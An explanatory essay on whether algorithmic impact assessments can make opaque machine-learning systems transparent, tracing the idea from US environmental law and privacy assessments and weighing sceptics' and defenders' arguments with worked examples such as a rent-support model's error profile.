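# Can impact assessments make opaque machine learning systems transparent?

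## What impact assessments are and why machine learning models are opaque

An impact assessment is a structured process in which an organisation identifies the likely effects of something it plans to do and the measures it will take to limit harm. The term also refers to the document this process produces. Governments first required impact assessments for projects that alter the environment, such as railways and dams. Since the late 2010s, researchers and lawmakers have applied the idea to software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, which teacher gets a poor rating, or where the police patrol. Assessments of such software are called algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs).

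Much of this software now uses machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from past examples without engineers writing out the rules. Often even the engineers cannot explain how the model gets from its input to its output. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether an AIA can make such a model transparent, and part of the disagreement is over what "transparent" should cover.

### From environmental law to algorithms

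These schemes descend from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute built on an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. Congress required the statement because witnesses at a 1969 Senate hearing, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, had urged it to include something "action-forcing". Before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment, the responsible official must describe the action's impact, any unavoidable damage, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would use up permanently. The agency must consult other agencies and publish the statement.

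The agency need not then choose the greener option. The Supreme Court held this in 1980 and again in May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. NEPA requires "in essence, a report", the Court wrote in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, and an agency may weigh the consequences as it reasonably sees fit under its other laws. The duty still has force, because opponents of a project can sue if a statement is missing or inadequate. ACUS notes that agencies have frequently lost these suits, and the court then halts the project until the agency complies. Congress has since grown impatient with the delays. In December 2026 President Trump signed the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026). The version that senators had introduced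 in September, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), opened with a title on NEPA that included sections on the timing of reviews and on lawsuits.

Impact assessments then spread to privacy. Roger Clarke (2009), a consultant who wrote a history of privacy impact assessments, dates their spread to the mid-1990s, when privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia took them up. He identifies two ancestors, the environmental statement and "technology assessment", which a dedicated office carried out for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995. The change from "statement" to "assessment" was deliberate. People who lived near big projects had become cynical about statements, because a law that requires only a document makes it easy to produce one that glosses over the problems. An assessment was supposed to include the steps around the document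 too, namely early publication, consultation, further publication and review. Clarke offers two explanations for why organisations adopted the practice. They may have been giving up some power to a public that had lost patience with intrusive systems, or managing a business risk, since people avoid systems they distrust. Both motives are present in the debate about algorithms.

The best-known proposal for impact assessments of algorithms came from the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) recommended them to a new city task force, and in April of that year Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, set out a full scheme for public agencies. (The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had already suggested "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing.) Under their scheme, before an agency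 commits to a system, it publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", discloses the purpose, reach and timetable of each system it has or wants, assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and proposes how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public then comments. Anyone who thinks the assessment is inadequate can challenge it before an oversight body or a court, and the agency repeats the process on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

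Because of a recent case in New Orleans, Reisman and colleagues wanted assessments to cover every system, however an agency acquired it. The data company Palantir had given the city's police its software free of charge, so there was no purchase that might have alerted the city council. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues also wanted more than European data protection law provided. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data, but by their account those assessments are not made public and outside researchers have no set role in them. Under NEPA, a successful challenge only makes the agency finish its paperwork, whereas they wanted a challenge to be able to stop a harmful system from going into use. Governments have so far required less. Canada requires what *Governing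 Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes as a checklist-style version for federal agencies, and the EU's AI Act contains a related duty for some users of high-risk systems.

### The usual parts of an assessment

Suppose a city's housing office plans to use a model to sort applications for rent support into those staff can pay at once and those an investigator must check first. Schemes differ in detail, but an impact assessment of this plan would normally have seven parts.

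1. A description of the system: its purpose, the data that go in, the output, and what staff do with that output.
2. The groups it affects. Applicants come first, but a long check also affects their children and landlords.
3. The likely harms, such as a late payment that leads to an eviction.
4. The safeguards, for instance a time limit on checks and a caseworker who can overrule the model.
5. Sign-off by an official who answers for the decision to go ahead.
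6. Publication, in full or in summary.
7. Review after a fixed period, or when the system changes.

The third part is the most difficult. *Assembling Accountability*, a comparison of assessments across several fields by the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes impacts from harms. An impact is something an assessor can measure, such as a hiring program making more errors about women than about men. The harm is that a woman unfairly loses the job. Assessors work with impacts because they can count them, but they can miss the harm altogether if they choose the wrong impact. Harms can also occur without errors. A face recognition system that picks the wrong man may lead to a false arrest, but one that works perfectly may frighten people away from a demonstration, which no accuracy figure would show.

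An impact is also the difference between what happens with a system and what would happen without it, and only one of these will occur. The housing office should therefore compare the model's mistakes with those its caseworkers would have made without it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, call this sort of exercise "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". They are more concerned about who approves the assessment. They use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an actor who gives an account and a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. In US environmental law these are generally separate bodies, but with privacy assessments the agency often judges its own work and declares it adequate, so readers have little reason to trust the assessment beyond the agency's reputation.

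### Why a trained model is hard to read

The housing office could use five rules instead of machine learning. It could pay an applicant at once if she is an adult, lives in the city, earns less than a set amount, has savings below a set amount and receives no other housing support. Anyone can read these rules. An applicant whose case goes to an investigator can find the rule she failed, then check and dispute the figure in her file. She can also argue that the rule itself is bad.

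Now suppose the office uses a neural network, the type of model behind most recent AI. It turns each application into, say, fifty numbers: income, age, months at the present address and so on. A first layer of 1,000 small units takes in all fifty. Each unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products together with one further constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive or a zero if it is not. In symbols, unit *j* computes

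*h*ⱼ = max(0, *w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ₅₀*x*₅₀ + *b*ⱼ),

where the *x*'s are the facts about the applicant, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. A second layer of 1,000 units does the same with the results of the first, and a last step turns everything into one score. The first layer has 50,000 weights and the second a million.

These numbers are set by training, not chosen by a person. Training starts from random weights. The computer scores past applications whose outcome the office already knows, measures how far off the scores were, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting model may sort new applications well, but the income limit is not written down anywhere in it. Income affects the score through a thousand routes at once, and its effect along each depends on the other forty-nine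 facts.

The models behind chatbots do broadly this kind of arithmetic with billions of weights. Printed at 5,000 to a page, ten billion weights would fill two million pages. A clerk with the complete printout could check any single multiplication but still could not say why one applicant waited six weeks for her money. Researchers have learned to attach meanings to some internal parts of such networks, but they are far from fully explaining how a network reaches its outputs.

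A computer can also learn a short points table or a small tree of yes-or-no questions from the same past cases. Models like these are called interpretable because a person can follow their calculations. The opacity described here occurs in large networks and other models in which very many learned numbers interact.

Size and form are only one reason why outsiders cannot see into a system. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), and much of the later literature follows her. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of skill, since most citizens, judges and officials have not learned to read code. The third is the scale at which machine learning operates and the way it arrives at an answer. One of Burrell's examples is a network that recognises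 handwritten digits. A person explaining how she tells an 8 from a 1 would mention loops and strokes, but the network's units do not divide the task that way, and its weights make little sense even to a specialist who has all of them.

Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A government can use law and contracts against secrecy, or deliberate opacity. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to make vendors waive trade secrecy over anything relevant to accountability, such as test results, and they doubt that a system's existence or purpose could ever be a trade secret. Opacity that comes from a lack of skill calls for training, or for experts who work on the public's behalf. None of these remedies helps with the third kind, technical opacity, because nobody has the missing explanation.

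### Two meanings of transparency

An office can still disclose a good deal about a model that nobody can explain. It can publish what the model is for, which past cases it learned from, what alternatives the office turned down, how often the model erred in tests and who is responsible for it. These disclosures provide process transparency, while model transparency is an understanding of how the model produces its outputs. An office can provide either kind without the other. For example, publishing the five rules would give full model transparency even if the office never revealed who drew them up or why. Publishing the two million pages of weights would provide neither kind of transparency.

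Process transparency is often not enough for the person affected, who wants a reason for the decision. It helps an applicant to know that a model sorted her file and which official she can complain to. But if she learns that the model wrongly delays four applicants in a hundred, she still does not know whether she is one of them or which fact in her file to dispute.

A regulator deals with thousands of cases and can learn much from error rates for different groups, records of the training data and the right to run tests. This evidence is not enough when the error rates look acceptable but the regulator suspects that the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the housing office, as distinct from the provider that developed or sold it. It needs to know when its staff should distrust an output. Test results can show which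 kinds of case the system gets wrong, but only among the kinds that somebody thought to test.

Most people don't even know that a system exists. Seattle passed an ordinance requiring city departments to disclose their surveillance tools, and Reisman and colleagues considered even the bare list valuable to researchers and residents. They recommend that an impact assessment include a detailed text for experts to scrutinize and a plain summary for everyone else. They also point out that understanding the mathematics of a risk score would not be enough, because judges and police officers influence its inputs and interpret its output. This is a reason to make the process transparent even when the model is perfectly readable.

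### The stages of development

What an assessor can know depends on when she writes the assessment. At the design stage, the provider or the deployer decides the purpose, the kind of model and the outcome it should predict. There is no model yet, so an assessment can record intentions and alternatives but not how the model behaves. During training, the choice of past cases matters most. If investigators used to concentrate on one district, for example, the records will show more fraud there. In testing before release, developers run the finished model on cases it has not seen. This is the first time anyone can measure its errors, and the last point at which they can easily hold it back.

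Once the system is in use, real applicants may differ from those in the test, and busy staff may approve whatever the model suggests. The provider will eventually update the system, by training it on newer data or by replacing the model, and earlier test results may no longer hold. Reisman and colleagues allow for such changes by letting an agency renew its assessment with a light revision only if neither the system nor its setting has changed significantly.

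Providers and deployers go through these stages at different times. A housing office that buys a finished product makes its assessment "before use", but long after the provider has completed design, training and testing, so the office depends on whatever the provider passes on. The provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, cannot know at the design stage that a housing office will later be a customer.

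People disagree about what an assessment can achieve when a model is opaque. Sceptics argue that assessors cannot disclose what they do not know, so an assessment leaves an opaque model as opaque as before. Defenders answer that assessors can disclose a system's data, its errors and the choices behind it without explaining the model, and that accountability mainly requires these disclosures. A third group wants the model made understandable before it is assessed, if necessary by replacing it with an interpretable one.

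## The case that an assessment cannot disclose what its authors do not know

Written out as premises, the sceptics' argument runs:

1. An impact assessment contains only what its authors know.
2. Nobody, the authors included, knows how the model turns its inputs into outputs.
3. Making a system transparent requires that knowledge.
4. So an impact assessment cannot make the system transparent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of assessments has to dispute at least one of them. The scholars closest to this view each argue for part of it, for different reasons.

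### The sceptics in their own terms

Christian Sandvig, who directed a centre for ethics and computing at the University of Michigan, testified on 2 May 2019 before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2019). After he said he was pessimistic about many transparency proposals, an MP, Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, asked whether algorithmic impact assessments might be a better answer. Sandvig replied that he did not see them as mainly a transparency proposal. They draw on environmental assessment, and although the people who write one may have to disclose something along the way, he did not think disclosure was the main idea.

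Sandvig also doubted that impact assessments would work. Some harms from algorithms are unforeseeable, and he feared that this group was "quite large". The proposals he had seen assumed that somebody could make an assessment at all. Yet many past scandals involved "things that no one would have wanted", and he found it hard to imagine that anyone would have foreseen some of them. This is a different kind of ignorance from the one in premise 2. Even the designers of a perfectly readable points table can fail to foresee what it will do to people, so solving technical opacity would not remove Sandvig's worry.

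Erskine-Smith pressed Sandvig, citing Canada's new questionnaire for federal departments, which uses eighty-odd questions to sort a planned system into one of four levels of risk. Sandvig agreed that making an organisation think about adverse effects was useful, but he complained that transparency promises more than it can deliver, citing Facebook's news feed. The company used to say that it ranked posts by three factors, later by dozens, then by hundreds, and Sandvig thought the number had passed 300. He thought a published list of the factors would have some value, though perhaps not much.

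In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) ask whether anyone can ever open a "black box" and, if so, whether that would be enough. They argue that people who can see a system too easily assume that they know how it works and can govern it. They list ten limits of the transparency ideal, and *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) picks out two that matter here. The first is the confusion of seeing with knowing. The clerk with two million pages of weights has seen the whole model but cannot explain it, so a housing office could not solve the problem by simply attaching the model to its assessment. The second is the assumption that a system will not change while someone examines it. An office may describe its model accurately in June and then retrain it in September. Nahmias and Perel (2021), in *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI*, also name change,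 along with opacity, as a reason why oversight of AI is hard.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, states most precisely what follows from premise 2. He divides opacity much as Burrell did in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020). He argues that systems with technical opacity, which he calls "naturally opaque", may require new forms of explanation. Without these, he argues, we must either accept that nobody can explain some machine-made decisions or keep some decisions away from machines.

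Chesterman's choice between the last two depends on why people want an explanation. Regulators approve drugs that work in trials even when nobody is sure how they work, and Google's programmers could not say how their program AlphaGo found the strategies that beat a champion at the board game Go. Good results are enough in such cases, but not for a judge, whose authority rests partly on public reasons that a higher court can examine. He extends the point to public authorities that decide people's rights and obligations. An official who cannot say how she reached such a decision may be in the same position as one who unlawfully handed it to somebody else.

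On this view, no assessment could make a naturally opaque model suitable for criminal sentencing. But Chesterman also wants any decision to use an opaque system to be conscious and informed, and to take the risks of opacity into account. Somebody has to write that decision down and defend it, and an impact assessment is an obvious place to do so.

### The charge of false assurance

Some sceptics think an assessment of an opaque model can be worse than useless. Sandvig told the committee that transparency rules can be counterproductive when nobody monitors what happens next, because such a rule "creates the impression that something has happened". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* attributes to Ananny and Crawford a similar warning that visibility can create false confidence in systems too complex for people to understand. A completed form looks much the same whether or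 not the office understands its model. Data & Society add that AIAs may fail if agencies fall back on assessing themselves with narrow technical metrics, which are the easiest to supply.

The evidence for this charge is mostly indirect. Chesterman cites a survey of Canadian lawyers and judges about software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. They did not consider such tools especially reliable, but favoured them partly because using a score made others less likely to blame them for the outcome. The survey was about scores, not assessments, but a signed assessment could also protect an official from blame, and an official who wants that protection has no reason to look hard for gaps.

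### Which systems the argument covers

The second premise is true of fewer systems than the debate suggests. The most famous "black box" in the legal literature, the risk-scoring software COMPAS, is a poor example. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge cited his COMPAS score, among other things, in sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the software had calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis could not complain that the judge had used information withheld from him, because the judge did not have it either.

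But the company did have it. Chesterman describes the software's score for violent reoffending as the result of an equation that weighs a person's history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. A company employee could have written that on one page. The ignorance in the courtroom resulted from deliberate opacity, and an assessment could have remedied it if the law had required the company to supply the formula.

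The premise is much stronger for a large neural network, but it still needs careful wording. Developers can change one input, rerun the model and see how the score changes, so they know something about the model even though they lack a full account of it. If premise 2 means only that they lack a full account, the argument proves only that an assessment cannot contain one. It leaves open how much a partial account is worth.

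### Whether people meet the standard

Another objection to premise 3 is that human decision-makers would fail the same test. When Loomis appealed, the state's lawyer remarked that nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head: "it's a black box, too." Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) turn this remark into a philosophical argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They think critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent people are.

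People who make this case can draw on psychology. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then by sleight of hand showed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the public's unease about algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. Sandvig told his audience of politicians that an MP who names a few reasons for entering Parliament has not captured the full complexity of that decision.

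Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithmic decisions should come with explanations similar to those people give one another, rather than accounts of a tool's "architectural innards". They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which we make sense of someone's behaviour by citing beliefs, aims and reasons. People justify their actions this way without mentioning neurons. An applicant for rent support would be told that a gap in her income record had counted against her, rather than being told about the thousand units in the tool's first layer.

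The philosopher Scott Hill disagrees in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He restates the argument in two steps: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, demanding more transparency from it is mistaken. He attacks only the second step. He argues that even if people and machines are equally opaque, their hidden workings differ. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their workings are fairly uniform, and we have long experience of what they produce. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is a machine that follows its instructions in a strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. His everyday example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque model may discriminate in new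 ways that are harder to detect. Hill would be just as wary of a new kind of human who varied and changed as fast as AI does, so in his view the higher standard is not a prejudice against machines.

This is a good answer to the claim that equal opacity settles the matter, but it depends on facts that differ from case to case. A housing office that replaces forty caseworkers with one fixed model gets more uniform decisions, because the model scores identical applications identically and the caseworkers may not. The office also takes on the risk that one hidden error will recur in every file. It would have to find out whether the model is stable and safe enough, and Hill gives no measure of this.

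Some philosophers offer another answer, that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it later. If a caseworker says she refused an application because payslips were missing, and then approves a similar file the next week, colleagues will call her inconsistent. She therefore has cause to make her stated reason her real one. In follow-ups to the photograph experiments, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when they chose again. But a program that generates explanations for a separate model's outputs ordinarily does not change how that model behaves.

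The double-standard argument weakens premise 3, because it makes requiring a complete account of a model's workings seem odd. But it helps impact assessments less than one might expect, because the lower standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose requires a reason for the decision, and an assessment written before the system goes into use contains no reasons for any particular decision. It can at most commit the office to providing them.

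### How American agencies had to report missing information

The first premise is in a sense a truism, but authors know some of the limits of their knowledge and can disclose those too. American environmental law required such disclosure for more than four decades.

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversaw how agencies carried out NEPA, issued the rule in 1978. An agency that lacked relevant information or faced scientific uncertainty had to say so in its environmental statement. If the missing facts were essential to a reasoned choice and the cost of getting them was not exorbitant, the agency had to get them. If the cost was too high, or nobody knew how to get them, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk of going ahead without them. If it went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was. For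 example, when the Army Corps of Engineers considered an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, a court required an analysis of what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo there.

Government agencies and developers came to dislike the worst-case requirement. In proposing to drop it, the Council on Environmental Quality (1985) complained that it had led courts to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the principle that an agency need not chase every remote speculation. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) then rescinded it with effect from 27 May of that year. The duty to admit a gap survived. In the new version, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Incomplete or unavailable information*, an agency "shall always make clear that such information is lacking", and it still had to obtain essential information at any cost short of exorbitant. Where it could not,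 its statement had to include four things:

1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
2. an explanation of why the information mattered for judging the foreseeable harms;
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence that did exist;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harms, by methods that scientists generally accept.

Agencies had to assess even unlikely catastrophes, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) counted them as "reasonably foreseeable" if the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture.

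Opponents of two projects argued that agencies still had to prepare worst-case analyses, although the Council had dropped the requirement. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed and ordered the analyses, as Masterman (1989) explained in *Worst Case Analysis* shortly before the Supreme Court took up the cases. One case concerned a dam in Oregon. The other, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, concerned a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, where opponents feared for a herd of mule deer. In May 1989 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. It held that NEPA itself had never required a worst-case analysis and that the Council had good reason to replace the requirement, since critics had objected that it drew attention to highly speculative harms.

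The rest of the rule lasted until 2025. That February, after an executive order directed it to propose doing so, the Council withdrew all of its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April. The statute, as Congress had amended it in 2023, required agencies to use reliable data but did not explicitly require them to say what was missing. Since the withdrawal, an agency's duty to admit a gap has depended largely on its own procedures. Courts are also less likely to step in, because the Supreme Court held in its May 2025 ruling on the Utah railway that judges should defer to agencies over how much detail a statement needs.

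The rule is a counterexample to the idea that assessors who lack knowledge have nothing to disclose. It also shows that premise 1 wrongly treats their knowledge as fixed, because an agency that had not counted the deer could be required to count them. Technical opacity is different, since no amount of money can currently buy a full account of a large network, but the rule also covered cases in which information was missing and "the means to obtain it are not known".

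The rule applied only to foreseeable harms, so it did not cover Sandvig's unforeseeable ones, and nobody can declare a gap she has not noticed. The 1986 change also gave agencies less reason to investigate what they did not know. Under the old version, an agency that did not know had to publish the worst that might happen, which gave it a motive to find out. An agency that can satisfy the law with a sentence regretting what it does not know may use the same sentence every time. Much therefore depends on the consequences of admitting ignorance, which in Canada depend on how the questionnaire scores an unknown answer.

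### A "not known" entry for a model

If the housing office had to follow the 1986 rule for its rent-support model, a useful entry would list each gap separately and give its cause, because a secret, an unexplained calculation and a test nobody ran call for different responses. Saying only that the model is complex and not fully understood would be accurate but nearly useless. The entry would also state what evidence the office has and what it will do in the meantime.

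| What the office does not know | Why | What it has instead | What it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model combines fifty facts into one score | Nobody can say | Error rates on past applications | Have a caseworker write her own reason, from the file, for every investigation |
| Which past cases the provider left out of training | The provider will not tell | A one-page summary from the provider | Demand the records in the contract, or not buy |
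| How often the model errs for applicants with no fixed address | The test data contained too few of them | A handful of cases | Keep these applications away from the model |
| Whether the error rates will hold after a rise in rents | It has not happened yet | Results from earlier years | Test again every six months and stop above a set error rate |

Only the gap in the first row is due to technical opacity. An office could fill the gaps in the second and third rows with money, law or effort, and a general remark about black boxes would obscure that.

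The Wisconsin Supreme Court has already required something similar. It upheld Loomis's sentence but ordered that any future report containing a COMPAS score carry a written warning. According to Chesterman, judges learn from the warning that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret, that no study has yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population, that some studies raise questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that users must keep readjusting it as populations change. The warning gives judges several reasons not to rely on the score, but it doesn't explain how the score was produced.

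The warning has nothing that corresponds to the table's last column. The chief justice added that a court may consider the score but must not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to maintain in one's own thinking. Chesterman doubts how well such safeguards will work, because judges are under pressure to use these tools and have little experience evaluating them. An instruction such as "decide these applications without the model" is easier to check, because an auditor can see from the files whether staff obeyed it.

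An applicant whose money is late can learn from the first row of the table that the office never had an explanation for her score. She can raise this before a tribunal if the caseworker's written reason is simply the model's output.

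## The case that choices, data and errors can be disclosed without explaining the model

Defenders of process transparency reject the sceptics' third premise, that making a system transparent requires knowing how the model turns inputs into outputs. People at the housing office, or at the company that sold it the model, decided what the model should predict and how high a score an applicant needs to get her money. They can write down their reasons in ordinary language, and once the model is running, anyone with access to the files can look for its mistakes.

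### A record of design choices

Before an employer can train a model to screen job applicants, somebody has to define a "good employee" by something measurable, such as sales figures, years at the company or performance review scores. Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that many such choices are defensible but lead to different results for different groups, and that performance scores contain the biases of the people who gave them. In an AIA, the developer would have to explain why it chose this outcome and these training data, whether it tested others, and whether cost ruled them out. An employer that bought a finished product would have to say which alternatives it tried and why it rejected them, and neither would need to understand the model's weights to answer.

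The answers matter in court. Under American employment law, a rejected applicant may be able to show that a model puts women or a minority at a disadvantage, but Selbst argues that the outcome will depend in practice on whether the employer was at fault, for instance by passing over a less discriminatory model. When he wrote, employers had no regulatory reason to test alternatives or keep records of the tests, so evidence of fault might never exist. An impact assessment written beforehand would create a record of which alternatives the employer considered.

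Selbst thus wants assessments to make developers think about harm while the design is still easy to change, and to leave a record that courts and lawmakers can use later. He thinks the method fits situations in which the harms are hard to measure, the people who could measure them have little reason to, and the public can't find out any other way. But in these situations a regulator depends on the firm's cooperation, because only its staff have the necessary knowledge. The firm wants to make money and avoid lawsuits, and a plaintiff's lawyer would look for frank notes about rejected alternatives. Under this pressure, staff can reduce open questions to boxes that they tick once the design is finished. Selbst expects early reflection to improve systems only at firms that feel some social obligation beyond complying with the law. He doubts that outside assessors would solve the problem, since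 their income would depend on the firms they assess.

Selbst is more hopeful about the record, because lawmakers can learn from it even if not every firm complies fully. Suppose a hundred makers of hiring software file assessments, many of them thin, and sixty report that they trained their models on performance scores. A regulator would then know where to look for bias across the industry. Firms also tend to copy one another, so a few leading companies that document their work well could change what the rest consider normal. He advises regulators to ask for information at points where developers pause anyway, and to build on documentation standards that engineers have already written.

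But a firm can leave out an embarrassing alternative and still produce a record that looks complete. If many firms leave out the same thing, lawmakers will draw the wrong lesson. Selbst considers AIAs a second-best policy in the long run. He thinks face recognition may need stricter rules immediately, and he takes seriously the worry that legislators may get only one chance to regulate, so a weak law could take the place of a strong one.

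### Explanations at three levels

A record for courts and lawmakers does little for an applicant whom the housing office has just refused rent support. In Europe, much of the debate about such people has been about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to an explanation. The legal scholars Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) consider that question too narrow. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, they want organisations to produce "multi-layered explanations" as part of the assessments that the regulation already requires. An earlier conference version, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* (2020), distinguishes general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups, and legal justifications of individual decisions.

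At the housing office, the general layer would cover the model's purpose, its data and the staff who can overrule it. For the group layer, the office might tell people with irregular wages that the model refuses them twice as often as salaried applicants with the same yearly income. The individual layer would be a letter telling one applicant that her savings of 9,000 exceed the legal limit of 8,000.

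The office can't write that letter in advance, but it can specify in the assessment what every such letter must include, who writes it and what evidence it must cite. The applicant can then check the stated ground against her bank statement, even though the letter does not explain the model's score. But if a caseworker looks for a lawful ground only after the model has marked a file for refusal, she may find one in many files, while applicants whom the model favoured never face the same search. Each letter would be correct, but the office would still be treating people unequally, and only the group layer would show this.

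The earlier version also describes explanation as a circular process rather than a one-time statement by an organisation. For example, if several applicants with foreign payslips won their appeals, the office would re-examine its figures for that group, and then perhaps the training data.

### Why secrecy may hide poor work

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make the most detailed case for disclosure without explanation. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another who cannot easily monitor the work, as when a builder works on a house while its owner is abroad. They treat the public as the principal and whoever designs, buys or uses a decision system as the agent. They include private employers, landlords, schools and lenders as agents because anti-discrimination laws give these organizations duties to the public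 as well as to their owners.

An agent can do too little work or work on the wrong thing. A judge or official will be criticized if a defendant she released commits a crime, but hardly anyone notices when she detains a defendant needlessly, so she has a motive to err toward detention. Buying software does not remove such motives, because the people who design and choose it have motives of their own. Amazon, for instance, developed a CV-screening program that was supposed to make hiring more neutral, but the company trained it on its own hiring history, and it put women at a disadvantage.

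On this view, technical opacity is partly the decision-makers' own doing, because they choose the kind of model. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a more readable model would often perform nearly as well. Even where it would not, decision-makers can still disclose what the model predicts, where its training data came from and how it performed in tests. They may also use the model's opacity as an excuse, claiming that nobody understands it when asked for information they already have. Cofone and Strandburg are therefore more suspicious when someone deliberately withholds information than when nobody has it.

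They are also sceptical of the two usual excuses for withholding this information. The first is that people would "game" the system by making themselves look eligible when they aren't. This can happen only if the model relies on an imperfect proxy for what matters and people can easily change the facts it uses. For example, a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service could safely announce that it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, because few people would do that much just to look devoted. If it looked for a single ten-hour stint, applicants could easily game the requirement, but that would have been a poor criterion even if the charity had kept it secret. Disclosure can sometimes ruin an accurate method, however. Police may accurately identify gang members by their visits to a hideout until the gang hears of the method and moves.

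The other excuse is trade secrecy, which the law protects partly so that inventors can earn back what they spent. An agency that builds its own system, or pays a company to design one, has already covered that cost. This excuse is stronger when a company sells a finished, high-quality product in a competitive market. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg argue that buyers often cannot tell good decision software from bad after years of use, so a market without disclosure may reward the wrong products. Neither excuse applies to a table of error rates, because it would not help competitors copy the system or applicants game it.

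### A worked error profile

An error profile records how often a system errs, in which direction, and for which groups. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive if it is good for the person concerned. A false negative therefore denies someone a thing she deserves, and a false positive grants someone a thing she does not deserve. (Engineers often use the terms the other way round in crime prediction, where a "positive" is a person whom the model labels dangerous.)

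Suppose the housing office lets its model refuse applications outright. The office later asks experienced caseworkers to re-examine 2,000 applications, half from people born in the country and half from people born abroad. They find that 500 people in each group qualified for support. The model had refused 50 of the qualified applicants born in the country and 150 of those born abroad.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
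|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused | 50 (10 per cent) | 150 (30 per cent) |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly paid | 150 (30 per cent) | 50 (10 per cent) |
| All errors | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Applications granted | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

A qualified applicant born abroad is three times as likely to be denied support as one born in the country. If the model had treated qualified applicants born abroad like the others, 100 more of them would have received support. The gap in error rates is twenty percentage points, which chance cannot plausibly explain. If the model erred equally often in both groups, samples of this size would differ by more than five points only about one time in twenty. With only 20 qualified people in each group, the same gap could well be due to chance. The caseworkers established all this from the files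 and the model's decisions, without looking inside the model.

In the bottom half of the table, the model makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 applications in both groups. An office that published only its accuracy could truthfully report 80 per cent for each group and conceal that the mistakes mostly benefit one and mostly hurt the other. Cofone and Strandburg call this "disparate asymmetry" and give COMPAS as their example. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not. An overall error rate can also hide less accurate decisions for one group. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another has an overall error rate of only 10 per cent if the second group makes up about 22 per cent of the applicants.

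The profile narrows down the cause but doesn't settle it. If the model had also wrongly paid 150 of the unqualified applicants born abroad, and only 50 of the others, it would be less accurate for people born abroad, perhaps because its training data included too few of them. The table shows instead that it is stricter with them. It may have learned this from the decisions of caseworkers who distrusted foreign documents, or it may give low scores to anyone with a short history at one address, wherever they were born. The office would need different training data in the first case and different inputs in the second. A description of the training data might help the office decide which explanation is right, but the office might also have to experiment on the model.

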